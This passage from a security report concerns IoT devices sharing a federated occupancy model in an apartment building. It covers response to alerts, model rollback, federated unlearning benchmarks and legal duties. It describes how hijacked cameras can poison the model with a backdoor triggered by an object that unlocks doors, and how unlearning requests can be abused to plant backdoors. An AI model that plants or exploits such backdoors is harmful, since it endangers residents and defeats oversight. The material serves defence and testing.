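Disconnecting a device after an alert takes very little time. In *Closing the Loop*, Korkmaz, Bicakci and Uzunay (2026) connected an anomaly detector to RADIUS, a system that many organisations already use to decide which devices may join a network. The combined system disconnected the test device an average of 336 milliseconds after an alert. It also revoked the device's certificate so the device couldn't reconnect. Nearly all the delay came before the alert, because the detector needed three suspicious readings in a row and readings came once a minute.

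The detector caught all 24 attacks the team tried, after learning from less than six hours of normal traffic. But the test covered a single motion sensor, and the detector flagged 4 of 137 normal readings as suspicious. At that rate, the building's 1,000 devices would produce about 42,000 suspicious readings a day. Alerting only after three in a row would reduce these to about 36 false alerts a day if the readings were independent. But consecutive readings share three-quarters of their data, so false ones probably come in runs and cause more alerts than that.

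Automatic disconnection also gives attackers a new way to disable working devices. In these tests, the hostile traffic came from another computer, and the system removed the device that this computer was attacking, imitating or exploiting. A burglar could flood a working camera with unwanted packets to make the building's own defences disconnect it permanently.

A milder first step would be safer. The router could move the suspect camera into a quarantine zone where it can reach only its maker's update service, while the server stops accepting the camera's contributions and the hub treats its readings as unconfirmed. The manager would then check the camera before revoking its certificate. If the alarm were false, the building would have lost the use of only one camera for a few hours.

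### Going back to a clean model

Cleaning or replacing the camera doesn't remove what the others learned from it. The most dependable way to remove that is to restore a version of the shared model from before the compromise. Suppose the attacker took over the camera on day 40 and the manager found out on day 60. If the server keeps every evening's model, it can restore the one from day 39 and lose 21 days of learning.

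Restoring a model works only if the restored version predates the attack. The attack may have begun long before the first alarm, so the manager should check attestation results, connection logs and update records for earlier signs. If the start date remains uncertain, it is better to go back too far than not far enough. For example, losing a few weeks of learning matters little for a model that predicts when flats are empty.

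Storing old versions of the model takes little space. A model with a million parameters takes about 4 megabytes, so 300 daily versions fit in 1.2 gigabytes. Storing every contribution from 600 devices over the same period would take about 720 gigabytes and conflict with deleting contributions for privacy.

After restoring the model, the server can train it again on data from the uncompromised devices. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that even complete retraining fails if unidentified poison remains in the data. This could easily happen in the building. If 200 televisions had played a film of people walking around, the uncompromised cameras would have stored false examples of occupied rooms. The devices should therefore delete any training examples they recorded during the attack and any labels that came from the poisoned model.

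### Making a model forget one device

Federated unlearning tries to remove one participant's influence without losing everything learned since. Subtracting a hijacked device's latest contribution is not enough, because the other devices began the round from a model that already contained its earlier contributions. Suppose five devices each hold a value for one parameter, the average is 4, and the hijacked device's value is 12. Removing that value lowers the average to (5 × 4 − 12) / 4 = 2, but the remaining four values still reflect some of the attacker's earlier influence.

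One common method starts from this corrected average and then trains the model to do worse on the removed device's data while limiting how far its parameters move. Cai and Zhang (2026) call this projected gradient ascent in *Asynchronous Federated Unlearning with Invariance Calibration for Medical Imaging*. They compared it with other methods, including their own, AFU-IC, in a simulation with five participants and a backdoor in a model that classifies brain scans. They measured how often the backdoor worked immediately after unlearning and again after ten rounds of ordinary training.

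| Method | Time | Backdoor success immediately after | After ten more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 5,420 s | 30% | 30% |
| Projected gradient ascent | 2,850 s | 36% | 91% |
| FedRecovery | 1,280 s | 32% | 89% |
| FedEraser | 2,150 s | 25% | 26% |
| FedOSD | 1,180 s | 24% | 24% |
| AFU-IC | 295 s | 28% | 28% |

The retrained model never learned the backdoor, so its 30% presumably reflects ordinary mistakes. Gradient ascent and FedRecovery only suppressed the backdoor, and later training on the honest participants' data brought it back, although every method had at first seemed to work when compared with that 30%. A defender who tested the model only once, before the later training, would have missed the backdoor.

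*FedCARE* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found similar variation with ten participants and small colour photographs. Retraining took 7,892 seconds and removed the backdoor. Six unlearning methods took between 200 and 4,023 seconds and left it working 0% to 39% of the time. FedEraser, which removed the backdoor in Cai and Zhang's test, left it working 13% of the time here. When Li and colleagues followed their own unlearning step with ordinary training instead of their protected version, the backdoor worked 46% of the time. *MUBox* (2025) also reports that how well unlearning works varies with the kind of poisoning attack.

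A backdoor may be unusually easy for a model to forget. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) explains that the backdoor's false labels conflict with everyone else's data, so further training can help to remove it. A compromised device's subtler influence on the model may overlap with what honest devices taught it, and removing the backdoor doesn't prove that this influence is gone.

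The fastest unlearning methods also rely on the departing participant, which is unsafe if that participant is compromised. Most of this research concerns privacy, such as a hospital withdrawing its patients' data, so AFU-IC and FedCARE both have the departing participant carry out the unlearning on its own data. In AFU-IC, the server then uses that participant's result as the basis of the new shared model, so an attacker who had hijacked a camera could replace the whole model. *BadFU* (2025) describes how attackers can use unlearning requests to plant backdoors. For instance, a device could contribute a backdoor along with data that hides it, then ask the server to forget only that data.

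For the building, restoring an old version is the better choice. Unlearning makes more sense when training was very expensive or the compromise began so long ago that no useful clean version exists. The server and the uncompromised devices should carry out the unlearning, and the manager should test for the backdoor again after several more rounds.

### How stale devices bring the poison back

A thermostat that was offline during the restoration still has the poisoned model when it reconnects. Suppose the backdoor depends on one parameter, which the attacker raised from 0 to 10 and the server has since restored to 0. The thermostat's own data doesn't contain the trigger, so training on that data leaves the parameter at 10.

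If the server mixes in complete models, as the simplest asynchronous method does, the thermostat will undo part of the repair. That method might give a very stale model a mixing weight of 0.15, which would raise the parameter from 0 to 1.5. Five such thermostats in a row would raise it to 5.6. If the server instead adds only the difference between the model each device received and the one it returned, the thermostat contributes no change and the parameter stays at 0. Networks without a server are especially vulnerable because neighbours average complete models. In a ring, one stale neighbour would raise the parameter to 3.3 in a single exchange.

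These figures follow from the formulas. Cai and Zhang tested continued training but not devices returning with the old model, so it is unknown how often a returning device would revive a real backdoor. To prevent this, the server should reject any contribution based on a version from the compromised period, using its own record of which version it sent to each device. A returning device should install the restored model before it trains or makes another prediction. It must also delete its saved copies of the poisoned versions, because a later rollback could restore one.

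### What separation costs

Every barrier that slows an infection also blocks useful communication. If each flat is its own zone, a camera in the corridor can't warn the hubs about an intruder, and a thermostat can't learn directly from the one next door. Separation can also weaken other defences. A hub may need a sensor in another zone to confirm a report from its own camera. Without that sensor, it has to rely on devices that could all be under one attacker's control.

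The manager can restore the most valuable connections one at a time. The corridor camera could send each hub a short, fixed-format message containing only a time and a number of people, and the hubs would have no way to reply. Malware could not easily spread through such a channel. For shared learning, the 600 training devices need a connection to the server but not to each other. Connecting them only to the server replaces hundreds of thousands of possible routes with one per device. It also concentrates the risk in the server, which therefore needs the strictest protection in the building.

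That arrangement is much better at stopping malicious software from spreading than at stopping model poisoning. A harmful contribution from flat 12 travels to the server by the permitted route, and the server sends the resulting model to every other flat the same way. The manager should close that route as well, unless the shared model has proved clearly better than models trained in single flats.

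## Testing the network and meeting legal duties

The apartment building now has a filter on the training server, checks in the hubs, rules for updates, separate zones and fixed limits in the locks. Each defense may work by itself while an attacker exploits gaps between them, so the manager has to test the security of the building's whole network by attacking it. No product-security law in force in December 2026 requires anyone to do this, though some of these laws help the manager get information from the device makers.

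### Products that pass alone and fail together

The burglar's film on the television kept the door unbolted even though the camera, hub and lock all worked as designed. Testing each product alone, even 1,000 times, would have missed this, because such tests check what a product does without checking the assumptions it was built on.

A tester can find such failures by working through the influence map. For each arrow, the tester writes down what the receiving device assumes about the sender, then makes that assumption false. For the hub, that could mean playing the film. The lock assumes that a command from the hub reflects a resident's wishes, so the tester sends one that doesn't. A flat whose map has 12 arrows needs 12 tests. Breaking the assumptions two at a time adds 66 more. At least the ones that involve the lock are worth running, because many of its protections rely on a second device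 to confirm what the first reports.

Testers should not try to unlock doors in occupied flats. It is safer to use a spare flat with real devices, connected to a copy of the training server, and to simulate the devices in the other 199 flats with software. The real devices reveal physical effects that a simulation would leave out, and the simulated ones let testers try an attack that hijacks 200 cameras at once.

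### Five tests for the building

| Test | What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Informed attackers | Controls all 200 simulated cameras, knows every rule and threshold, and tries to plant a backdoor | The backdoor may get into the model but never unlocks a door |
| Mixed versions | Runs old and new cameras, hubs and locks together, and interrupts some updates halfway | No new mistakes in the list of dangerous cases |
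| Late contributions | Holds back 100 thermostats for a week, then releases their contributions together | The server rejects any that started from an old or withdrawn model |
| Compromised maker | Uses a test key to sign a faulty update, once for each of the five makers | The release stops at the first group of flats |
| Lost connection | Cuts the Wi-Fi, the internet, one maker's cloud or the power, for an hour, a day and a week | Each device keeps to its fixed limits, and every door opens from the inside |

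The testers in the first row should have the defence's source code and settings, because an attacker can buy the same hub and study it. Only the keys and the server's random choices should stay secret. Several defences described earlier did well until somebody designed an attack specifically for them. The testers therefore need time, perhaps two weeks, to invent attacks, and another attempt after each repair. A team that only repeats published attacks will mostly be testing the defence against attacks its designers already knew about.

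Tests of mixed versions should also account for attackers. An attacker who can block a camera's updates can choose which versions run together, so testers should look for the worst permitted combination as well as trying the common ones.

The compromised-maker test shows whether the wait between stages of a staged release is longer than the time needed to detect a fault. Suppose the first stage covers ten flats and the second starts 24 hours later. If the manager needs 30 hours to notice that the cameras in those ten flats report no movement, the faulty update will already have reached the second group. If the compromised maker is the lock maker, the network can detect little before the damage happens, so the test mainly shows how many doors would fail and whether ordinary keys still work.

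Reconnecting after an outage can be riskier than the outage. A thermostat that has lost power may restart with its clock set years back and accept an expired update list as current. Hundreds of devices may also request the model at the same moment. The tester should keep recording until everything has returned to normal and try one attack during the recovery.

All this requires the makers to supply test keys and software that imitates their devices. They are more likely to agree before the manager buys 200 cameras than afterwards.

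### Three things to measure

The first measure is harm per compromised device:

harm per device = (dangerous events during the attack − dangerous events without it) / number of compromised devices

A dangerous event could be a door that stays unbolted overnight in an empty flat. The tester should separately count residents who can't get out, because no number of correctly bolted doors makes up for one trapped resident. If an attack through 200 cameras leaves 50 extra doors unbolted, the harm is 0.25 doors per camera. But one flaw was enough to capture all 200 cameras, so the harm per break-in is 50 doors. The manager needs both figures, because harm per camera is more useful for judging how well the filter works, while harm per break-in is closer to what an attacker gains by finding one flaw.

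The second measure is the time to detect the attack, from the first hostile action until somebody responds. An alarm that nobody reads doesn't stop the clock. The third is the time to restore, from that response until every device is running clean software and a clean model, including the thermostat that was offline on the day of the repair. If the harm is steady,

total harm = harm per day × (time to detect + time to restore)

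For example, an attack that leaves three doors unbolted each night, and takes 20 days to detect and one day to repair, causes 63 unbolted door-nights (three doors for 21 nights). Halving the detection time would cut the total to 33, but halving the repair time would cut it only to 61.5. A manager with those results should pay for better monitoring before faster recovery.

A network that passes every test may still be vulnerable. If an attack fails n times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Sixty failed attempts are therefore consistent with a success rate of 5%, and lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300. The limit applies only to the attacks tried and assumes that the attempts are independent, so playing ten different films on the television is a more informative test than playing one film 60 times.

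The manager should set the pass marks before testing, since almost any result can look acceptable afterwards. Testing is finished when every result meets its mark and the manager has accepted the worst outcome of each test. The manager should repeat the relevant tests whenever something on the map changes, such as the addition of a new maker or a camera model that counts differently, and after any unexpected intrusion.

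### Where the technical standards stop

Standards can save the manager some of this work by setting a minimum for each product. The main one for household devices is EN 303 645, *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things*, from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI. The current version, 3.1.3, dates from September 2024, and Germany began adopting it as a national standard in August 2026, according to DIN's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things*. The standard covers passwords, reports of flaws, software updates, secure communication and behaviour during outages, among other things. It is voluntary, as Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, explains in *Consumer IoT*, although some laws have made parts of it compulsory.

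The standard covers a device and its interactions with associated services, such as the maker's cloud, but not everything another company's product might do with the device's output. It also requires devices to validate the data they receive, but a hijacked camera's false count of 12 movements is still valid data. A camera, hub and lock could all meet the standard and still fail together in the television test.

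ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, is more relevant to the building's problem. The risks it lists as setting AI apart from ordinary software include data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. Its 13 principles include securing the supply chain, documenting data and models, testing, and monitoring how a system behaves. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on a UK government code of practice. A companion document explains how to assess whether a system conforms.

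The AI standard is deliberately general. It calls for "appropriate" testing but doesn't, for example, set a limit on how often a backdoor may succeed. It also indicates which kind of organisation is mainly responsible for each principle, and allows one company to have several roles. In the building, however, devices from three makers develop one model, so the makers would have to agree which of them counts as its developer. The standard cites the 2023 edition of NIST's guide to adversarial machine learning, although NIST published a new edition in March 2025. The guide defines the attacks and discusses the limits of known defences, but doesn't set requirements for a product to pass.

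NIST's guidance for makers of connected devices is more open about what a maker can't do. Fagan, Megas and colleagues write in *Foundational Cybersecurity Activities for IoT Product Manufacturers* (2026) that makers can't build an absolutely secure product, only one that is "securable by customers in deployment". They recommend nine activities, three of them for the period after sale. Consumer Reports' *Comments on the Revision Draft of NIST 8259* (2025) had welcomed the addition of support through a product's end of life. The guidance covers the whole product, including its app and cloud, but leaves the customer to secure the network around it. That is realistic for a company with a security team, but in the building the job falls to the manager, who may have little training in it.

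Factories and power plants have received stricter advice about AI. In December 2025, US and Australian cybersecurity agencies and partners in several other countries published joint principles for using AI in industrial control. They advise operators to keep people responsible for decisions, to be able to keep running safely without the AI, and not to let language models make safety decisions. The advice isn't binding and concerns a single operator's plant, but the last point also applies to the building's locks.

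### The law in December 2026

| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | UK product security regime | US Cyber Trust Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Reporting since 11 September 2026, main duties from 11 December 2027 | In force since April 2024 | Voluntary, with the first labels due in 2027 |
| Updates | Free security updates, automatic by default where suitable | No duty to provide any | Detailed requirements not settled |
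| Support period | Normally at least five years | Any length, but the maker must publish it | The maker's promise, shown through a QR code |
| Reporting | Exploited flaws and severe incidents, to the authorities | A public contact for people who find flaws | Complaint procedures under discussion |
| Learned behaviour | Not named in the main requirements | Not covered | Not settled |

The Cyber Resilience Act is the strictest of the three. *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that a maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available, or within a month for a severe incident. Makers file these reports on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity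 agency, according to its *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026). Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) point out in *Get Ready* that before these rules, companies' disclosure of flaws depended mainly on voluntary sharing.

The deadline for the final report depends on how quickly the maker produces a fix. If a fix took 181 days, the median in the study of Pixel phones, the final report could arrive on day 195. The early warning goes to the authorities, and in exceptional cases a national response team may delay passing it to its counterparts in other countries, according to the European Commission. Makers also have to inform affected users, so the manager should hear about an exploited flaw in the cameras. But the camera maker has no clear duty to warn the company that runs the occupancy model, which may need the warning most.

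The reporting duty already applies to products sold before 2027. Most of the act's other duties won't apply to those products unless somebody substantially modifies them, so the rules on updates mostly won't cover the devices now in the building. From December 2027, makers of new products will have to assess risks, repair flaws without delay, keep an inventory of software components and support each product for at least five years, or for its expected life if that is shorter. The dates have not changed so far. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, from July 2026, repeats both and announces non-binding advice on support periods, reporting and what counts as a substantial modification.

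It is unclear how far the act covers what a device learns. Its main requirements protect data, commands and programs against unauthorised changes, and a court could decide that these include a shared model. Makers must also limit the harm that a product does to the availability of other devices' services. This duty applies much more clearly to a botnet flooding a website than to a camera sending misleading contributions, because the hub and lock remain available. A poisoned model that opened doors would probably count as a severe incident once its maker knew about it, but the 24-hour reporting period would not start if nobody detected the poisoning.

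The EU's separate AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to resist data poisoning and adversarial examples, and adds rules for systems that continue to learn after sale. A model that predicts when flats are empty is probably not high-risk under the act's definitions, even though it influences locks. The EU revised the act in 2026 with a package that, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, delays some duties and simplifies others for smaller organisations.

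The UK rules are narrower and have applied for longer. They ban universal default passwords and require makers to publish a way to report flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. A maker could legally promise only one month of updates, but publishing the period still helps the manager compare products before buying and plan for the end of support. The rules cover what makers do at the point of sale and in their published statements, so a maker wouldn't break them if its hub learned to open doors at the wrong time.

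The Cyber Trust Mark is a label for consumer devices, overseen by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). It has progressed slowly since the government announced it in July 2023. The first lead administrator withdrew in December 2025, and the FCC named the ioXt Alliance as its replacement in April 2026. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* reports that security controls and testing methods are still undecided. The FCC is now consulting on the details, including whether cameras, baby monitors and children's products need more frequent checks after sale. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) gives 23 December as the deadline for comments.

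The label's definition of a product excludes third-party components outside the maker's control. A labelled camera could therefore contribute to another company's unlabelled model. Wiley's lawyers also note that the label does not protect makers from lawsuits.

### When one maker's camera opens another's lock

Suppose maker A fails to fix a flaw in its cameras. An attacker hijacks them and plants a backdoor in the occupancy model, which maker B runs. When a delivery bag with the trigger appears, B's hub sends an unlock command and maker C's lock opens. An intruder enters and injures a resident, whose losses come to €30,000. The intruder and the attacker are most obviously to blame, but the resident may never find them.

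Each maker has an argument. A can say that its cameras only sent numbers, and that B chose to learn from them. B can say that its hub followed a model corrupted by A's devices. C can say that the lock carried out a properly authorised command. Asking who caused the injury doesn't settle it, because a change by any one of them would have kept the door shut:

| One change | Why the door stays shut |
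|---|---|
| A repairs its cameras in time | The attacker can't poison the model |
| B takes the median across makers | The cameras alone can't plant the backdoor |
| C's lock requires a button press before unlocking | The hub's command isn't enough |

B seems to bear the most responsibility because it alone could inspect the contributions, test the model and decide what the hub could do with a prediction. A is still responsible for leaving a known flaw open, and its share should grow if it knew attackers were using the flaw and told nobody. C's defence is weakest if a cheap fixed limit would have prevented the injury, but it may be good if the building asked C to remove the limit for convenience.

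New EU rules will make a claim like this easier. The revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and doesn't require an injured person to prove negligence. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the resident can claim the full €30,000 from any one of them, and the companies divide the cost among themselves. A third party's crime doesn't reduce what the resident can recover.

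The directive covers injury and damaged property, but it isn't clear whether it covers theft, which most burglary victims would claim for. It also doesn't apply to the devices already in the building, which fall under older national rules. The resident still has to show that something was defective, although a court can order the makers to disclose evidence and can presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

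B's evidence may be missing because the server deletes each contribution after inspecting it, to protect residents' privacy. As a compromise, the server could save one daily total per maker. For a model with a million parameters, three totals take about 12 megabytes a day, or 4.4 gigabytes a year. Each total hides a single flat's contribution among 200, but an investigator could still see which maker's devices pushed the model towards the backdoor. The investigator could then rebuild the model without the cameras' totals and check whether the door still opened. The answer would be approximate, because the thermostats trained on a model that the cameras had already changed.

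The makers should settle most of this by contract before connecting their products. A could promise to warn B about intrusions within 24 hours, since the Cyber Resilience Act already requires A to prepare an early warning by then. B could promise to keep the daily totals and to stop accepting A's contributions after a warning. C could state which commands its lock will never accept from a hub. The makers should also agree in the contract how to divide any compensation, because otherwise the company with the most money may have to pay before they have settled each company's share.

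### Whether the rules should be binding

Buyers can't see how secure a camera is, and a weak one often harms somebody else. When Mirai's hijacked cameras helped take Twitter offline, most of their owners probably noticed nothing. Neither the maker nor the buyer has much to gain from preventing this harm, which is a strong reason for binding rules. A voluntary label also tends to attract makers that already take security seriously, so the company behind the building's TV boxes is unlikely to apply for one.

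Supporters of voluntary schemes reply that makers cooperate more readily when they have a choice. In the FCC's *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024), the trade association CEDIA argued that the programme had to be voluntary to gain momentum. The programme's delays since then weaken this argument, but most came from disputes over who should run it. Binding law has also been slow. The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022, and its main duties begin in 2027.

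Small makers have a better objection, which is that much of the cost of an assessment is the same however many devices a company sells. If that fixed cost came to €100,000, a maker of 2,000 locks would pay €50 per lock and a maker of a million would pay 10 cents. A long support period is also harder for a small team to promise. Tsai (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, quotes the developer Ron Elemans, who complains that five years of free updates start again with each purchase. If such costs drive small companies out of the market, the building could end up with devices from fewer makers, and a flaw in one maker's products would affect more of them. The EU has tried to reduce the burden on small firms by publishing guidance with 67 practical examples and by exempting them from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

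Rules could also lock in designs that become outdated. A law that had required FLAME, which did fairly well in the benchmark of aggregation rules, would now require a filter that XFED defeats. Certificates can become outdated too. The FCC's staff favour renewing the label every three years, while an advisory committee of stakeholders recommended five. Even in three years, a model that changes nightly would go through about 1,095 versions. Makers would stop retraining if every version needed a new assessment, but without any reassessment the certificate would soon describe a model that was no longer in use.

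Regulators can avoid much of this by approving the limits on learning instead of each version. The US Food and Drug Administration already does something similar for medical devices that use AI, letting a maker describe planned changes and how it will test them, then make those changes without a new application. For the occupancy model, an approved plan could cap any one maker's influence, set the tests each version must pass and list the actions no prediction may trigger. B could then replace its aggregation rule whenever a better one appeared.

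The wider argument about EU regulation is unlikely to end soon. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry finds the EU's deregulation too slow while digital-rights groups think it goes too far. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the AI Act excessive, argues that the 2026 changes merely bought time. Much of that dispute concerns broad rules for AI and gives little reason to oppose narrow duties for connected devices. Requiring a published support period costs a maker almost nothing. Requiring makers to warn the companies that learn from their devices would cost little more, and it would close a gap in both EU and UK rules. Full testing of a mixed network is expensive, so it makes sense to require it first from the company that runs the shared model, and only where that model can affect something like a lock.
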